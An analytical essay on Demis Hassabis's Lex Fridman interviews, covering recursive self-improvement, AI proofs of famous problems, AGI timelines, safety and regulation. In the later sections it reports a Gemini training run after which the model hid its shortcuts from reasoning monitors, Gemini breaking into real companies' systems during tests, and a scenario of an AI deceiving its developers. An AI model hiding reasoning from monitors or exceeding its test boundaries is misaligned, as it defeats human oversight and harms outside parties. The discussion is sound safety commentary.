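Hassabis called such improvements incremental. He said AlphaEvolve worked well when given a very specific goal, but "make a better version of yourself" was too unconstrained. He gave the transformer as an example of a real leap, and doubted that a system like AlphaEvolve could have invented it in 2017. Humans were still making various decisions in the process. He saw no reason why a system couldn't eventually run the whole process itself, but he wasn't sure this was desirable, because it could bring a hard takeoff, a very fast rise in capability driven by systems that improve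 themselves. The headline of 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), on his conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, calls recursive self-improvement frightening.

Fridman countered that a series of small improvements might slow down. Hassabis agreed that it would if there were nothing else. They are right if the gains shrink. Suppose one round of self-improvement makes a system 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many rounds there are. If every round adds 10 per cent, the system becomes twice as good in under eight rounds and keeps improving. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't need leaps if small gains keep coming at the same rate.

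There is now some evidence on that rate. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This counts against the idea that AI-assisted progress must quickly fade. But Hassabis already thought AI was good at well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

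### Is a conjecture harder than a proof?

Hassabis told Fridman in 2025 that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than solving one. He said AI might soon prove quite hard conjectures and "maybe eventually" settle a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. But he didn't think any system could pose a question that the mathematician Terence Tao would find deep.

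AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem less than 14 months later. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. They showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

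A third result makes a good comparison with AlphaEvolve's. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n^ω steps for very large n, and mathematicians spent decades trying to find the smallest possible ω. Strassen's method gives about 2.81. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, applied repeatedly to larger tables, give about 2.79. Human researchers had reached about 2.37 by more abstract methods. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's result, an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 2.25. Hassabis said in 2025 that nobody had a system that had unequivocally made big leaps, though he had been willing to count Move 37 as something like one. OpenAI's result is surely a big leap.

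None of the three is an invention in his strict sense. In 2022 he said an AI would deserve the credit for a Nobel-type discovery only if it came up with the conjecture "out of the blue", without a human specifying it. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Institute published the exact terms of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The matrix result comes closest, because many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the system had to find the right statement as well as prove it.

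Still, a scale of creativity is too coarse if it puts a clever Go move and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same middle level. Long proofs also depend on new intermediate claims, and choosing those well is a kind of conjecturing.

Hassabis's ranking looks wrong for people in the most famous case. Riemann stated his hypothesis almost in passing in a short paper, and the proof took 167 years. The ranking has held up so far for machines, probably because of how they learn. A proof checker can immediately verify whether an argument works, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward, but no program can score how deep a question is. Hassabis similarly said in 2025 that coding and mathematics had turned out to be easier for AI than people expected because a computer can generate examples and verify them.

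Evidence from ordinary research also suggests that taste is lagging behind. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. This is one organisation's judgement, and the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. Still, these results came in the same month as the Riemann proof, and that contrast is the jaggedness Hassabis described.

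### The forecasts in late 2026

Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he used to. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and by October he said two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal in October. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, so the exact path is disputed. The latest range points to late 2028 or 2029, a year or two before the date he gave Fridman. He attached a probability of 50 per cent to his 2025 forecast, but reports of the October forecast give no probability, so it is hard to say how much more confident he has become.

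His view of what AI still lacks has changed much less. According to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk published in June, he said AI's next hurdle was to start asking questions, and that agents also needed lasting memory. He had told Fridman much the same about questions a year earlier, when AGI seemed further off. The reports don't show whether he now expects a solution soon or has become more optimistic about scaling.

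Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, expects an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", to arrive sooner. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg put the chance at over 50 per cent, with 65 as a provisional figure. By minimal AGI, Legg means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Those tasks don't include discovering relativity, so both men could be right even if Legg's milestone arrives years before Hassabis's.

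*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates than Hassabis does. Its panel considered AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047. This test is stricter than Hassabis's definition in covering every such occupation, but it doesn't require Einstein-level inventiveness. A system that met his definition, with no large gaps and the inventiveness of the best scientists, should come close to passing the panel's test. The gap of nearly 20 years therefore mostly reflects disagreement about the pace of progress rather than different definitions. The panel gave its answers in April and May, before AI had solved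 any of the Millennium Prize problems.

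## What did Hassabis say about the dangers, and how hard did Fridman press him?

In both interviews, Hassabis warned that people may misuse AI and that AI systems may act against what people want. In 2022 he thought language models weren't ready for wide release, but by 2025 his laboratory was making one of the most widely used. Fridman never asked him to explain the change.

### Tools first

Three weeks before the 2022 interview came out, the press reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Fridman asked Hassabis whether he had ever encountered a sentient language model. Hassabis said he had not, and that no system of the time had "one iota" of consciousness. He thought Lemoine was projecting, because people readily see purpose even in inanimate things. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions,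 had fooled some users too.

Hassabis described this as his personal feeling from using such systems every day, which is weak support by his own account of consciousness. He argued that we take other people to be conscious because they behave as we do and their brains are made of the same material. A machine can't meet the second condition, so we would have to judge it by behaviour, and ELIZA shows how badly behaviour can mislead us. A better argument would have been that LaMDA began each conversation afresh, since he said that consciousness probably requires memory and preferences that stay consistent over time.

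Hassabis advised building AI systems as non-conscious tools first. Fridman asked why they should always be tools and not friends. Hassabis didn't rule out going further, but he wanted people to understand the tools before doing so.

He was just as cautious about releasing language models. Developers didn't understand them well enough "to deploy them at scale", he said, and needed better guardrails and ways of analysing them. He wanted careful, controlled tests instead of live experiments on the public. A fault in a game or a photo app is easy to fix, he said, but a powerful AI system could do a lot of harm before anyone fixed it.

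DeepMind had taken this kind of care with AlphaFold, consulting about 30 bioethicists and other experts before releasing it. Specialists can work through the ways someone might misuse AlphaFold because it does one job, but a panel of 30 couldn't do that for a chatbot that answers questions about almost anything.

### From "not ready" to "relentless shipping"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March, less than nine months after the interview. Releasing Bard wasn't Hassabis's decision, since DeepMind was still separate from the group that built it. In January 2023 he urged caution about AI in a TIME profile, according to generationux's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Urges Caution on AI* (2026).

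Hassabis was responsible for Gemini, which Google released in December 2023. Within three months its image generator was producing pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating people for about six months. Hassabis had advised against testing AI live on the public like this. The damage was minor compared with the disaster he had feared, so the episode is evidence that he had relaxed his conditions, but not that doing so was dangerous.

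On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025, Hassabis praised the "relentless shipping" of Google's AI products and gave two arguments that bear on the change. He said chatbots let ordinary people experience advanced AI for themselves, which helps society debate it and adapt. He also said people who understand what AGI could do want to work at the frontier, where they can influence how it develops. In 2022, he had similarly said he hoped DeepMind would be "in the vanguard".

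Every laboratory can make the argument about influence, and each one that joins the race puts more pressure on the others. Hassabis's argument would be more convincing if he had named something a rival did more safely because Google was at the front.

Neither argument addresses his original objection that developers didn't understand the models. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". By his own account, the field still hadn't met the condition he set in 2022, though Gemini had been on the market for two and a half years.

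### Two dangers and no number

In 2025 Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom). Hassabis declined to give a number because it would imply a precision that nobody has. He said only that the risk of catastrophe was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". This fits the one-sentence statement he signed in May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

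Hassabis had good reason not to give a precise figure, since there are no past cases to count. But Fridman could have asked for a range, because "non-negligible" could mean 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and a plan that makes sense at 1 per cent may be reckless at 30.

Fridman asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing AI or about AGI itself, perhaps secretly getting better at deception and then escaping. Hassabis said the two risks were equally important and operated over different timescales.

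Hassabis favours open science, but openness also helps individuals and rogue states that want to use AI for harm, and he had "not heard a clear solution" to that. AI might give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, but only if the monitoring AI is itself reliable. The problem is hardest with models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026 he warned that such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

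Hassabis addressed loss of control in a single sentence of his answer, about keeping more autonomous systems within their guardrails. Three months earlier, DeepMind's researchers had published a long paper on this, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They proposed training models to be trustworthy, with AI helping people judge the models' work, and then monitoring the models in case the training failed.

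One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Hassabis recommended in his 2026 essay that this reasoning be kept readable. But readability isn't enough if the reasoning leaves out what a monitor needs to know. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts that it discussed in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In other tests, built to tempt the model into sabotaging safety monitoring, it didn't sabotage it.

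Controlled testing has also proved less safe than Hassabis suggested in 2022. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI"). In October 2026, Hassabis said in a speech in Dublin that that year's hacks by AI agents had done little damage only because the systems weren't yet powerful enough. He expected bigger ones within a year or two if security didn't improve (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026).

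### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

Hassabis argued in 2025 that AI could do enormous good or enormous harm, and that nobody could say how likely either was. He concluded that the only rational approach was to "proceed with cautious optimism". The same premises could equally support slowing down. He also said the world probably needed ten times more research into the risks. If that research would teach us a lot, that is a reason to wait for some of it, because we could still build AGI after a delay but might not recover from a catastrophe.

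A rough calculation shows how strong the case for delay can be. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8 billion. On these numbers, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than:

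60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 per cent

Counting future generations would lower the threshold further. Someone who considers the risk non-negligible can't easily rule out that a year of extra safety work would reduce it by three-quarters of a percentage point.

Hassabis said he would be "really worried for humanity" without AI, given problems such as climate change and ageing. This is a good argument for building AGI eventually, but a weak one against waiting a few years. Competition is a stronger argument against waiting, because if one careful laboratory stops and the rest carry on, the risk may not fall and could even rise. The case for delay therefore depends on the leading laboratories slowing down together.

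Hassabis has since moved towards that position. In his 2026 essay, he again recommended cautious optimism, but he also wrote that the field wasn't giving itself the time it needed to reduce the technical risks. He proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". He didn't say what evidence would justify a slowdown, and without agreed criteria, a laboratory that is ahead can always argue that it isn't needed yet.

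### Who should be in charge?

Fridman asked his most pointed question near the end of the 2022 interview, when he asked whether Hassabis worried about the corrupting effect of power. He said Hassabis was probably the person most likely to control a superintelligent system, and that dictators always think they are doing good. Hassabis said he thought about it all the time. He tried to guard against it by staying humble, keeping his old friends from Cambridge, continuing to learn new subjects as a beginner, and working with ethical people. He added that no single person or organisation would run AI in the end, and that it should belong to humanity.

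These are good habits, but none of them would let anyone else stop him. The obvious follow-up was to ask who could overrule him or Google, but Fridman instead asked for advice for young people. DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, its parent company, and Google had ended the talks in 2021.

In 2025 Fridman asked how likely Google DeepMind was to win. Hassabis said winning was the wrong way to look at it, and that he tried to stay on good terms with the heads of rival laboratories in case they needed to cooperate on safety. Fridman also asked whether states would escalate the development of AI as a weapon, as in the Manhattan Project. Hassabis hoped for something more like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the world's best scientists carefully completing the last steps to AGI together. He thought China and the United States might at least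 need to agree on some basic standards.

His 2026 plan is more modest. Laboratories would keep competing, and a new American body would test their models. It would be modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less advanced models would be exempt. Testing shortly before release would do little about accidents during a laboratory's own testing, such as Gemini's break-ins.

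The plan also emphasises China less than his 2025 answer did. According to Brookings, he called at a G7 summit for a US-led body working with the "international democratic community". ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that China had called for a global organisation open to every country, and questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Hassabis hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards, but he hasn't explained how China would come to accept them.

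Other critics object to industry's role. Fortune (2026) quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said that self-regulation isn't viable and creates conflicts of interest. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, which partly addresses this, but most of the money would still come from the companies being tested. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also want outside testing before release.

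He has kept making the case in public. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that in Dublin he supported an international standards body but had not signed a letter from more than 400 scientists calling for similar limits. On 1 December he backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for AI regulation, according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

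### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis expects AI to disrupt work on an enormous scale. In 2025 he guessed that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over about a decade instead of a century. That would mean 100 times as much change per year.

The speed of the change may matter more than its size. When a trade declines over ten years, its workers have to retrain in mid-career, whereas a decline over a century gives their children time to choose different work. Even the slower change of the Industrial Revolution was hard on workers. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British wages barely rose during its first decades, although output per worker grew.

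Fridman asked how worried programmers should be. Hassabis talked mostly about the best ones, who he thought might become ten times more productive over the next five to ten years. Fridman pointed out that other kinds of programming, such as front-end web design, could lose much of their value. Hassabis agreed that people might have to retrain and expected new jobs to appear, but he didn't estimate how many existing jobs would disappear.

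He suggested a "universal basic provision", which would share some of the gains, perhaps as services. He also said society had to create abundance first and could then decide how to distribute it. That order is a problem because ownership of the AI systems gets settled while society is creating the abundance, and the owners may then be powerful enough to resist sharing it.

He urged economists and philosophers to start work on these questions, and Google DeepMind has since set up an institute that covers them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that its subjects range from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth. But The Decoder noted in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* that Hassabis did not sign a July 2026 letter in which AI researchers and economists warned of massive job losses.

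### Fridman's questions

Fridman asked about the dangers but seldom followed up. He introduced p(doom) as a "ridiculous question", probably more from habit than contempt, since he apologised in the same way for asking about energy and favourite video games. The chapter on p(doom) lasts four minutes and 42 seconds in a conversation of more than two hours. After Hassabis had described both dangers, Fridman said he tended to worry more about bad actors, and they stopped discussing loss of control.

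Fridman could have pressed further with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others that directly challenges the advice to proceed. He had brought it up, but took only the idea of research taste from it. In the scenario, American and Chinese developers race to build superintelligence, and an American company has to decide whether to keep going after it finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it. In one ending the company continues and the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other it slows down and people survive.

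When Hassabis told Fridman that a military escalation of AI would be "very dangerous" and not the right use of the technology, Fridman could have asked why Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The company did so in February 2025, and Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote the post that presented the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Less than three months earlier, in Fortune (2024), they had called for being "both bold and responsible".

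Fridman could also have asked about the safety report for Gemini 2.5. They discussed the model as a product, and he praised the number of Gemini products Google had shipped as "insane". Google had released the model to the public in March 2025 but published the report only weeks later, and critics found it thin. They said this broke a transparency promise Google had made at a summit in Seoul the year before, and 60 British politicians made the same complaint in an open letter that August.

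Critics have long complained that Fridman is too gentle with powerful guests. The headline of Julia Black's 2023 profile in Business Insider called his podcast a "safe space" for the tech elite. Fridman defends his approach by saying that he wants to understand how his guests think, and that empathy gets more out of them than confrontation.

The Hassabis interviews partly support his view. In a more guarded conversation, Hassabis might not have admitted that nobody has a clear solution to misuse, or said in 2022 that language models weren't ready. But Fridman could have stayed friendly and still asked him in 2025 what had changed since their earlier interview, when Hassabis said developers didn't understand these models well enough to release them at scale.
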